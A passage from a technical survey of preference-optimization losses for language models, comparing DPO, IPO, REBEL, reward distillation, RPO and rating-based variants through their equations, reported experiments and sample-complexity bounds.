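A loss can also have its minimum at the gap that the scores indicate. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=(h-\Delta)^2,\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Each training step raises the probability of the first response relative to the second if $h$ is below the target and lowers it if $h$ is above, with a strength proportional to the error. Swapping the two responses leaves the loss unchanged, so it needs no preference labels, and a developer with a reward model can generate and score as many new pairs as the budget allows. The reward model scores all the responses once, before training, and the rest of the procedure is the same as DPO's.

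Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it requires finite rewards, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and training pairs that cover every possible pair of responses. The last condition is the hardest to meet. With two or four responses per prompt, the loss fixes the probability ratios only among those responses, and the model has to generalise to the rest.

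Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the same squared error in repeated rounds. In round $t$ the current policy $\pi_t$ writes new responses, a reward model scores them, and training minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

The factor $1/\eta$ replaces $\beta$, and the previous round's policy the fixed reference policy. The gradient works as it does in reward distillation, except that it moves the policy a limited distance from the previous round's policy.

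REBEL's guarantee assumes only that the average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ on responses like those in the training data, which is milder than requiring exact agreement on every pair. Under this assumption, after $T$ rounds at least one of the policies has an average reward within roughly $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ of that of any chosen comparison policy. The constant $C$ is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability for a response and its probability under the distribution that supplied $y'$. If that distribution never produces some response that the comparison policy can produce, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound. When Gao and colleagues replaced the squared error with DPO's loss in the same loop, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against human summaries fell from 70.2% to 63.1%.

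### DPO as an infinite target gap

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) is the loss that NVIDIA introduced to stop DPO from unlearning good responses. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, extend it into a framework that contains most of the methods above. An RPO loss is a distance between the implicit gap and a target gap,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathbb{D}\big[\,h\,\|\,\eta\Delta\,\big],$$

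where $\eta$ converts the judge's scores into the units of the implicit reward. (This is a different quantity from REBEL's $\eta$.) One choice of distance is half the squared difference. The other, which NVIDIA used originally, turns both gaps into win probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}=q\log\frac{q}{\sigma(h)}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\sigma(h)},\qquad q=\sigma(\eta\Delta).$$

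This is the soft-label loss from the previous section, apart from a constant, so each training step pushes the model's win probability towards the judge's in proportion to the difference between them. The method assumes that the judge's scores, multiplied by $\eta$, are rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale.

As the target gap grows without limit, the probability $q$ approaches 1, the second term vanishes, and the first approaches $-\log\sigma(h)$, the DPO loss. DPO is therefore RPO with an infinite target gap for every pair. This target exaggerates the gap unless the winner would win every comparison.

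Other methods differ from DPO in the distance, the target or both. Label-smoothed DPO assumes each label is correct with the same probability $c$, which makes the target $\log(c/(1-c))$ for every pair, or about 2.2 if $c$ is 0.9. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed to fix DPO's overfitting, also has a constant target.

| Method | Distance | Target for the implicit gap $h$ |
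|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinite |
| Label-smoothed DPO | KL | $\log(c/(1-c))$ for every pair |
| IPO | Squared | $1/2$ for every pair |
| Reward distillation | Squared | The reward model's gap |
| REBEL | Squared | The reward model's gap, measured from the last round's policy |
| Original RPO | KL | $\eta$ times the judge's gap |

A constant target stops the implicit gap from growing indefinitely, but it still treats pairs scored (9, 8) and (9, 2) alike. Offset DPO distinguishes the two pairs but lets the gap grow without limit, because it applies DPO's infinite target to $h-\Delta_r$. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) groups Offset DPO with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy, divides log probabilities by response length and subtracts the same margin from every pair.

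### One pair under four losses

The table shows each loss's push on $h$, which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$, for a pair with a small target gap and a pair with a large one. Positive values widen the implicit gap and negative values narrow it. The offset here is the target gap itself, without the logarithm, and the squared loss includes the factor of one half.

| Target gap | Current $h$ | DPO | Offset DPO | Squared | KL (RPO) |
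|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.029 | −3.5 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | −4.0 | −0.018 |

In DPO's column, the push depends on $h$ in the same way for both pairs. At $h=0.5$ the nearly tied pair has reached its proper gap, but DPO still pushes it at three quarters of the initial strength. The unscaled offset pushes that pair even harder than DPO does at every value of $h$. Taking the logarithm of the score difference turns a difference of 0.5 into an offset of −0.69, which lowers the first push to 0.33, while a difference of 4 gives a first push of 0.80.

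The squared and KL losses have the same minimum but penalize errors differently. If the target gap is 4 and the model's gap has reached 8, the gradient is 4 for the squared loss and 0.018 for the KL loss. The KL gradient is small because the model's win probability, 99.97%, is close to the judge's, 98.2%. Near the target, the KL gradient is roughly the error in the gap times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the judge's win probability and $p(1-p)$ is the Fisher information of a single comparison. The squared loss penalizes an error of a given size equally at every gap, so the pairs with the most extreme scores dominate training. This helps if large score differences are accurate and hurts otherwise.

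### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

Comparisons between these losses are usually confounded because one judge provides the training scores and another evaluates the results. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using NVIDIA's reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM for both. They treated its scores as the ground truth, so they measured a method's success only by how much it raised those scores.

They started from Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 100,000 responses from a larger NVIDIA model. For each of 120,000 other prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the fine-tuned model wrote several responses and the judge scored them. The chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was picked at random from the rest. The evaluation used 1,024 held-out prompts from the same collection and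 805 from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the response of the fine-tuned model it started from. The 8B figures average three runs, most with 95% confidence intervals of one or two points, while each 70B figure comes from one run.

| Training method | Responses per prompt | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
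|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO (labels single responses good or bad) | 2 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| RPO, KL | 2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| RPO, KL | 4 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| RPO, squared | 2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| RPO, squared | 4 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| Online RPO, KL, true judge | 4 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
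| Online RPO, squared, true judge | 4 | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Online RPO, KL, learned judge | 4 | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| Online RPO, squared, learned judge | 4 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

DPO, trained only on the order of the scores, did as well as RPO with the KL distance, which was trained on the exact scores from the judge that later graded it. At 8B, the average reward was 5.503 for DPO and 5.496 for RPO, and at 70B DPO was slightly ahead. This is a substantial null result for the claim that DPO loses efficiency by discarding the size of the gap. The choice of distance mattered more than access to the scores. On the chat prompts, RPO with the squared loss was about seven points worse than DPO at 8B and nearly ten points worse at 70B, plausibly because extreme scores dominate the squared loss.

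Several features of the experiment favoured DPO, though. Pairing the best response with a random one tends to produce wide gaps, and DPO's infinite target does the least harm when gaps are wide. Sun and colleagues saved each model every 50 steps and kept the version that the judge scored highest on validation prompts, so DPO could stop before its implicit gaps grew too large. They also tuned $\eta$ between 1 and 100 for the KL loss. At $\eta = 100$, a score gap of 0.1 becomes a target of 10, which makes RPO practically the same as DPO. Finally, they used only one dataset size, and the win rate doesn't penalize divergence from the reference policy. The experiment therefore shows that the order of the scores can be enough with 120,000 well-separated pairs, but not whether it is enough with 5,000.

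Moving from two responses per prompt to four brought no consistent gain. On the chat prompts, two of the four comparisons improved and two got worse. Chen and colleagues also got mixed results when they made extra pairs from UltraFeedback.

The rows marked "online" use responses that the model writes during training. With the true judge scoring these responses, both distances improved on their offline versions. The KL distance did better than the squared one, by seven points at 70B on the chat prompts, and trained more steadily. Several runs with the squared loss crashed. Repeating ordinary offline DPO on fresh responses also raised the 8B model's win rate on the chat prompts, from 68.0% after the first round to 83.0% after the third, a larger change than any switch of loss produced at that size.

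The quality of the scores mattered most. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the preference pairs and used it in place of the true judge. The resulting policies barely improved on their starting point, with win rates between 52% and 59%. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Sun and colleagues tested learned scores only online, where training can push the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. This is less likely with a fixed dataset.

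### Gaps from a reward model trained on preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested learned rewards on fixed data. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, reward distillation and DPO tied, each winning 48.2% of direct comparisons. Distillation helped more when they deliberately biased the data. For a summarisation task in which the judge tended to prefer longer summaries, they built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the shorter summary won at least half of the pairs, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO.

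The reward model in these experiments learned from the same binary labels as DPO, so its scores contain no extra information about the size of the gaps. Any improvement must come from how the information reaches the policy. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) offers an explanation. A reward model ends in a single layer that maps a response to one number, whereas DPO's implicit reward adds up log probabilities for every token over the whole vocabulary. In experiments with randomly flipped labels, the implicit reward could memorise the flips, but the separate reward model could not. The separate model therefore seems to filter out noise that DPO would otherwise learn.

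Zhang and colleagues compared the losses on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and treating a separate reward model's judgments as ground truth. The average win rate was 63.3% for DPO and 64.6% for the squared distillation loss. Their own method, which trains on a mixture of the original labels and the reward model's win probabilities, reached 68.0%. Label-smoothed DPO reached only 54.7%, so a finite target is not enough by itself to improve on DPO. Its smoothing setting of 0.3 gives every pair the same target gap of 0.85, however far apart the responses are.

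The advantage grew when they flipped 30% of the labels. DPO then scored 49.1%, squared distillation 55.3% and the mixture 59.6%. With 45% flipped, the labels carried little information, and all three methods scored between 37% and 40%. The differences were smaller on larger models. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, squared distillation beat DPO by 16.6% to 15.1% with Mistral 7B but lost by 17.3% to 18.2% with Llama 3 8B. The mixture scored highest on both models, with 17.6% on Mistral and 19.3% on Llama. They took the DPO figures from an earlier paper, which makes gaps this small hard to interpret.

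*Beyond RLHF* (2025) also favours win probabilities over raw gaps, arguing that the squared loss has no clear statistical justification. It replaces REBEL's squared error with a KL distance between win probabilities, and the win rate on summaries rose from 71.0% to 73.8% at 2.8 billion parameters. The new loss also drops the reference policy from the implicit reward and adds a separate KL penalty, so the change of distance may not account for the whole gain. The new method beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, by 54.5% to 44.7%, but lost to it on Arena Hard, by 41.9% to 45.1%.

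Together with NVIDIA's results, these tests favour the KL loss over the squared one, but they provide little evidence that using the scores improves on well-tuned DPO. The clearest gains come when the labels are noisy or biased and the scores come from a reward model trained on those labels. The case for the scores would be stronger if the gains were largest where the scores contained information that the labels lacked.

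### Scale and errors

Like soft labels, any loss with a finite target needs scores in the right units. At the minimum of the squared loss, the difference between the two log probability ratios is $\eta\Delta/\beta$, so a score gap of $\Delta=4$ gives a difference of 40 when $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=1$. This difference depends only on the ratio $\eta/\beta$, so Sun and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 1 and tuned $\beta$. The KL loss needs both settings because $\eta$ also determines how close the judge's win probabilities come to 0 or 1.

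Offsets have the same difficulty. In the film review task, the logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the unscaled offset needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Amini and colleagues concede that the right scaling may depend on the task. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, raise a similar problem with SimPO's margin, which is hard to interpret when datasets have different reward gaps. They redefine the reward as a ratio between the chosen and rejected responses, which cancels the effect of $\beta$ and keeps the margin within fixed bounds.

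The other weakness is that the policy copies errors in the scores. Suppose a judge adds one point to the longer of two responses. If the shorter response is really better by 3, the scores show a gap of 2. The preference label is still correct, because the bias makes it wrong only when it reverses the order. But a gap-matching loss trains the policy toward the wrong gap, and more data from the same judge won't correct it. Zhang and colleagues derive an error bound with the same implication. It includes the reward model's average error, multiplied by the weight that training puts on that model's probabilities.

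Even so, training on an inaccurate gap can be better than training on sign labels, which push the gap toward infinity. In the earlier near tie, where the true gap was 0.1, sign labels led to a shortfall of 0.64. If scores overstate that gap by one point, a policy that matches them has a shortfall of 0.11. Inaccurate scores compare less favorably with a DPO run that stops early, as in NVIDIA's experiment.

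Fisch and colleagues try to limit the damage by using five reward models, each trained on a subset of the data with a different length bias. For each batch of examples, training moves the policy towards whichever reward model it already matches most closely, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This was generally the best method when the training data favoured short summaries, but a single reward model did better when the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs. The ensemble works only if at least one member lacks the bias in question, so the developer has to suspect the bias beforehand.

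*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers the margins for DPO from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might say, for example, that the preferred answer to one question beats its rival more clearly than the preferred answer to another question does. This gives the loss some information about the size of each gap without requiring anyone to assign numerical scores.

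## Guarantees on how many examples are needed

The experiments with gap-matching losses don't make clear how much data the scores save. Theorists address this question by proving upper bounds on a policy's shortfall after training on $N$ examples. Viano and colleagues make the most direct formal case for ratings. They give guarantees for DPO and for two losses that train on both labels and rating gaps, and they claim an "exponential improvement" when the ratings are accurate.

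### What the bounds depend on

One ingredient is coverage, which measures how well the dataset represents the responses that a policy writes. If the responses in the dataset come from a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y}\frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y|x)}.$$

This coefficient equals 1 when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are rare in the data. In the toy case with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimal policy has a coefficient of 1.75 if the data come from the reference policy. A policy that always writes the rarest response has a coefficient of 5. The main theorems use $C^{\max}$, the largest coefficient of any policy the model can represent. Viano and colleagues also prove versions that need only the optimal policy's coefficient, but these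 add a second penalty that can make training numerically unstable.

The bounds also depend on the reward range $R_{\max}$. True rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a range of 5 means that the best response beats the worst at most 99.3% of the time. The last ingredient is the rating error, the average squared difference between the true reward gap and the rated gap:

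$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_{\hat r})^2\big].$$

The average runs over pairs drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$.

For DPO, Viano and colleagues quote an earlier result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C^{\max}E_{\mathrm{DPO}}},\qquad E_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\frac{c\,R_{\max}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent and $c$ is a constant. The factor to notice is $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is about 485 million at a range of 5.

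### Two losses that combine labels and ratings

Rating DPO (RDPO) subtracts a multiple of the rating gap $\Delta$ inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(h-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\right).$$

This has the same form as the offset loss of Amini and colleagues, with an unscaled score difference. Viano and colleagues derive it differently, by adding the ratings to the reward in the KL-penalised objective, with weight $\beta/\beta_1$, and then repeating DPO's derivation. The labels determine only the part of the implicit gap that the ratings don't supply. A smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more weight.

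The proof treats the result as a weighted average of two reward estimates, one from the labels and one from the ratings, with more weight on the one with less error. The squared error of the average is at most $2E_{\mathrm{DPO}}\mathrm{Err}(\hat r)/(E_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\mathrm{Err}(\hat r))$, which gives a shortfall of order

$$\sqrt{C^{\max}\min\{E_{\mathrm{DPO}},\,\mathrm{Err}(\hat r)\}}.$$

The advantage fades as the dataset grows, because more labels reduce $E_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ but leave the rating error unchanged. Suppose $E_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is $10{,}000/N$ for $N$ pairs and the rating error is 0.5. With 1,000 pairs, the labels alone have an error of 10, so the ratings help substantially. The two errors are equal at 20,000 pairs. At 200,000 pairs, the labels have an error of 0.05, and the ratings no longer improve the bound.

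The theorem is hard to apply because the developer must set $\beta_1$ to $\beta\,\mathrm{Err}(\hat r)/E_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ to get the right weights, and neither error is known. The guarantee also measures the shortfall at a different KL weight, $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$, because adding accurate ratings to the reward has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

When the ratings are the better source, the bound doesn't depend on $N$, so it would hold after training on a single pair. This is because the theorem only considers policies whose implicit gaps stay within $R_{\max}$ of the scaled rating gaps for every pair of possible responses. Enforcing that restriction requires a function that can score any response, such as a reward model. A developer who has only $N$ recorded ratings can't enforce it, so those ratings are less useful than the theorem implies.

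The second loss, maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO), avoids this problem by treating each rating as a measurement. It assumes that the rated gap equals the true gap plus Gaussian noise of variance $V$, and that the noise is independent of the label. The likelihoods then multiply, so the losses add:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(h)+\frac{(\Delta-h)^2}{2V}.$$

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second is the squared distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues with a weight that depends on how accurate the ratings are. Since the terms are separate, a pair without ratings can still contribute its label. The shortfall is at most of order

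$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\min\{R_{\max}^2e^{R_{\max}},\;R_{\max}^2+V\}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This bound keeps falling as $N$ grows because the ratings are assumed to be right on average. A judge who systematically favours long answers would violate that assumption.

### What "faster" means here

ML-RDPO doesn't improve the dependence on $N$, since halving the bound takes four times as many examples under either kind of feedback. Ratings change the factor that multiplies $1/N$ from exponential to polynomial in the reward range. The table ignores constants and sets $V=1$.

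| Reward range | Best beats worst | Factor with labels only, $R_{\max}^2e^{R_{\max}}$ | Factor with ratings, $R_{\max}^2+V$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 181 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,710 | 26 | 143 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 53,700 | 50 | 1,070 |

At a range of 5, the labels-only guarantee requires 143 times as many examples to give the same bound on the shortfall. With equal numbers of examples, its bound is about 12 times as large, because the bound grows with the square root of that factor.

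These ratios compare two upper bounds, and an upper bound can be far above the true error, as the two bounds for labels alone show. As $V$ grows, ML-RDPO loses its rating term and becomes DPO, so the bound with the factor of 3,710 also holds for DPO when training keeps the implicit gaps within the reward range. The DPO bound that Viano and colleagues quote has a factor of about 12 billion for the same range.

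The bounds also favour ratings that are nearly worthless. When the true rewards span 5 points, the bounds favour ratings until $V$ reaches about 3,685, a standard deviation of 61. By the Fisher information calculated earlier, a label carries at least 24 times as much information as a rating with that much noise, at every gap within the range.

$C^{\max}$ can also grow exponentially with the reward range, so holding it fixed understates how many examples the bounds require. The theorems require a model that can represent the optimal policy for every reward function in the range, including one that gives the top reward to a rare group of responses and zero to all others. If the data come from the reference policy and the group has probability $e^{-R_{\max}/\beta}$, the optimal policy writes a response from that group about half the time. $C^{\max}$ is then at least about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}/4$.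 At a range of 5, this is 37 with $\beta=1$ and more than $10^{21}$ with the common setting of $\beta=0.1$. Using ratings doesn't remove this factor, so a developer can't use either bound to decide how many examples to buy.

### Whether the exponential factor is real

The exponential factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic function, where a large change in the reward gap barely changes the win probability. Its exponent depends partly on the proof, as in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

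*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) gives a sample-size guarantee for linear rewards that grows with $e^{2R_{\max}}$ instead of $e^{4R_{\max}}$. It tightens a step that many such proofs share, the conversion of an error in win probability into an error in reward. At a reward range of $R_{\max} = 5$, the older conversion multiplies the error by up to 22,300 and the new one by at most 151. Bounds on the squared error square this multiplier, which gives a factor of order $e^{4R_{\max}}$ for the older conversion and $e^{2R_{\max}}$ for the new one.

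A smaller exponential factor can still be unavoidable. Consider again the prompt with two responses where the better one's reward gap, $R$, just offsets its rarity under the reference policy. With $\beta=1$ and large $n$, the expected shortfall is roughly $e^{R}/(8n)$ after $n$ comparisons, versus $V/(8n)$ after $n$ unbiased measurements of the gap, each with variance $V$. At $R=5$ and $V=1$, learning from comparisons takes about 150 times as many examples to reach the same shortfall. Poor coverage doesn't cause this difference, because every example contains both responses.

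This example has no response of intermediate quality. If the data included some, a developer could measure a wide gap as the sum of narrower ones. Measuring a gap of 10 with a variance of 1 takes about 22,000 comparisons directly, but about 228 if the gap is split into four steps of 2.5. With steps of the best size, the number of comparisons grows as about $2.3R^2$, which is polynomial, like the number of ratings needed. So the exponential penalty depends heavily on which pairs the dataset contains.

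Published lower bounds don't show how often real datasets suffer this penalty. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier proofs that any learner may need exponentially many samples when the starting policy is unlikely to produce the best response even once. Ratings couldn't help in that case either, because the best response has to appear before anyone can rate it. The paper's own lower bound, which depends on coverage and the number of dimensions, covers every method that learns from a fixed set of preference pairs.

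*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies the easier task of learning which response wins each comparison when the learner can choose which comparisons to ask about. The leading term in its guarantee exceeds a lower bound by at most a factor of $1/(8p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the win probability at the widest reward gap. That factor is 2.8 at a gap of 3 and 19 at a gap of 5, so even for this easier task the theory is least precise when gaps are wide.

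### Choosing closer rivals

Viano and colleagues cite a conjecture that labels alone can't avoid the exponential on a fixed dataset, but note that collecting new responses can move it into lower-order terms. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee with no exponential at all, in which the number of samples grows with $R_{\max}^7$.

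Their algorithm, SE-POPO, uses a separate comparison policy to supply the second response in each pair. This starts as the reference policy. In each round, the model trains against it with the DPO loss plus a bonus for trying responses that might be better, and the resulting policy becomes the next comparison policy. While the comparison policy is still far from the best, each round narrows the gap in reward by at least a constant amount. After about $R_{\max}$ rounds, the responses are close enough in quality for comparisons to be informative.

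The guarantee assumes that win probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, although an appendix extends it to more general models. The factor $R_{\max}^7$ is also large, reaching 78,125 at $R_{\max}=5$. Ignoring constants, it only falls below $R_{\max}^2e^{R_{\max}}$ when $R_{\max}$ exceeds about 12.7.

The practical gains were modest. Mingyu Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On held-out prompts, evaluated with the same reward model used in training, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for repeated DPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, which used a different judge, the win rates were 40.1% and 36.1%. These experiments don't compare labels with ratings, but the proof shows that a developer who can collect new comparisons has another way to avoid exponential growth in the number of examples needed.

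### Reducing preferences to rewards

In some theoretical analyses, learning from preferences is hardly more difficult than learning from rewards. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) build an interface that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm run on comparisons. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new output, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that fit the data so far give that output roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without collecting any comparisons. Otherwise it collects many comparisons between the new output and one fixed baseline output, converts the win rate into a reward gap, and discards the reward functions that don't fit.

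The algorithm needs no more interactions with its environment than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons, however, grows with $1/a^2$, where $a$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into win probabilities. For the logistic function with gaps of up to 5, $1/a^2$ is about 22,600. This factor grows exponentially with the largest reward gap, but the theorem treats it as a constant. The result is most encouraging for robotics tasks where trials are expensive and the reward range is small. For a language model, generating responses is cheap and human labels are expensive, so limiting interactions helps less than limiting comparisons would.

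Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the labels have no noise, or if the function that converts reward gaps into win probabilities is unknown. Labels computed from fixed scores have no noise, so their interface would fail with them.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) favours preferences under some assumptions and ratings under others. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, much as a model answers a prompt. The paper models human ratings as keeping the right order on average but distorting the scale, with noise that can have heavy tails. In one example, the average rating is the square of the true reward. In that case, even with data on every action, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy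 shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. When the data cover only some actions, a standard cautious algorithm given only the variance of the noise may never find the best policy.

The guarantee for preferences assumes unbiased Bradley-Terry labels, and its bound on the shortfall shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. But the constant in the bound contains an exponential of $R\sqrt{SA}$, where $R$ is the reward range, $S$ the number of situations and $A$ the number of actions. With 100 prompts, four responses each and a reward range of 1, this exponential factor multiplies the required sample size by about $2\times10^{17}$. Under this bound, the faster rate would matter only for impossibly large datasets, although the number of examples actually needed is surely much lower.

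The result reverses when Ji and colleagues assume that both kinds of feedback have the same bias. For a choice between two actions with average ratings between 0 and 1, the number of ratings needed is less than $0.25\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons needed, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rating noise. Ratings therefore need fewer examples if the variance is at most 4. This threshold seems generous to ratings, because for two nearly tied responses, Fisher information puts the break-even variance at 1 when each rating and each comparison counts as one judgment. In either case the advantage is a constant factor, since the exponential stays bounded when the gaps are below 1. Ji and colleagues conclude that the theoretical advantage of preferences comes mostly from assuming that people compare with less bias than they rate.

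### Learning only which response is better

Most of the exponential bounds concern the size of reward gaps. Wills and colleagues ask what DPO guarantees about the direction. They define contextual preference accuracy as how often the trained policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. If $P^*$ is the highest possible accuracy and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest possible average DPO loss, any policy satisfies

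$$P^*-P\;\le\;\sqrt{2(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}.$$

A loss within 0.005 of the minimum therefore guarantees an accuracy within ten percentage points of the best. The reward range doesn't appear in this inequality. It appears in the bound on how quickly the loss approaches its minimum, but the explicit factor grows only roughly in proportion to the range. If the range is 5 and the sampling term is the only source of error, guaranteeing those ten points at 95% confidence takes about 7.4 million pairs. Doubling the range to 10 quadruples that number but multiplies $e^{R_{\max}}$ by 148. The number of pairs is far too pessimistic for practical use, but its growth rate suggests that DPO can learn which response is better without the exponential dependence on the range that comes with learning how much better it is.

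DPO can also rank responses correctly when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In the earlier example that no rewards can fit, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, so the log-odds of each win are 1. Wills and colleagues measure the inconsistency by adding the log-odds around the triangle, which gives $1+1-1=1$ instead of the zero that Bradley-Terry requires. The reward gaps that fit best in squared error are 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33, which still put the right response ahead in all three pairs, although each gap is off by 0.33 however much data DPO has.

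*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that the number of examples needed to learn an ordering depends on the margins between responses and on how well the comparisons connect them. The margins matter because an estimation error reverses two responses only if it exceeds the true margin between them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in how much reward a policy can gain from a limited number of comparisons. Its bound is the same for noisy Bradley-Terry labels and noiseless ones as the number of comparisons grows, although the constants differ. The proof compares every pair within a set of responses, so 5,000 comparisons cover a set of 100 responses.

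A correct decision doesn't guarantee a better response, though. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses can become less likely while their ratio moves the right way, and that the preferred response may remain the less likely one. Their theory also excludes labels with no randomness, so it doesn't apply directly to labels computed from fixed scores.

### Experiments with accurate and corrupted ratings

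Viano and colleagues tested their losses on UltraFeedback Binarized, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the trained models' responses against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO was best on Arena-Hard for all three models and second or third on AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO was best for Mistral and Zephyr, and RPO, the NVIDIA loss that matches win probabilities, was best for Llama. A loss that uses the ratings therefore beat DPO for every model on both benchmarks.

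This is better evidence for ratings than NVIDIA's null result would suggest, but some of RDPO's advantage might come from a weaker KL penalty. Viano and colleagues tried five values each of $\beta_1$ and $V$ on Zephyr and reused the best ones, $\beta_1=0.1$ and $V=0.01$, for the other two models. With $\beta=0.1$, accurate ratings on the Bradley-Terry scale would give RDPO an effective KL weight of 0.05, half of DPO's. A DPO run with $\beta=0.05$ would have tested whether the weaker penalty explains some of the advantage.

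At ML-RDPO's setting of $V=0.01$, the rating term dominates the loss. For a rating gap of 1, the loss has its minimum at an implicit gap of 1.003, compared with 1 for plain distillation. The labels add almost nothing, so ML-RDPO's advantage over distillation probably comes from optimisation. Viano and colleagues trained distillation with a tenth of the learning rate they used for most other methods.

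They present these results as a test of faster learning, but every method was trained on the full dataset. Measuring how many fewer examples are needed with ratings would require training on subsets of several sizes. The theory predicts that ratings have the largest advantage on the smallest subsets.

In a robustness test, the scores of the chosen and rejected responses were swapped in 10% or 30% of the pairs used to train Llama. RDPO quickly got worse with $\beta_1=1/40$, which puts high trust in the ratings, but hardly changed with $\beta_1=1/10$. Adding Gaussian noise to the scores led to the same conclusion.

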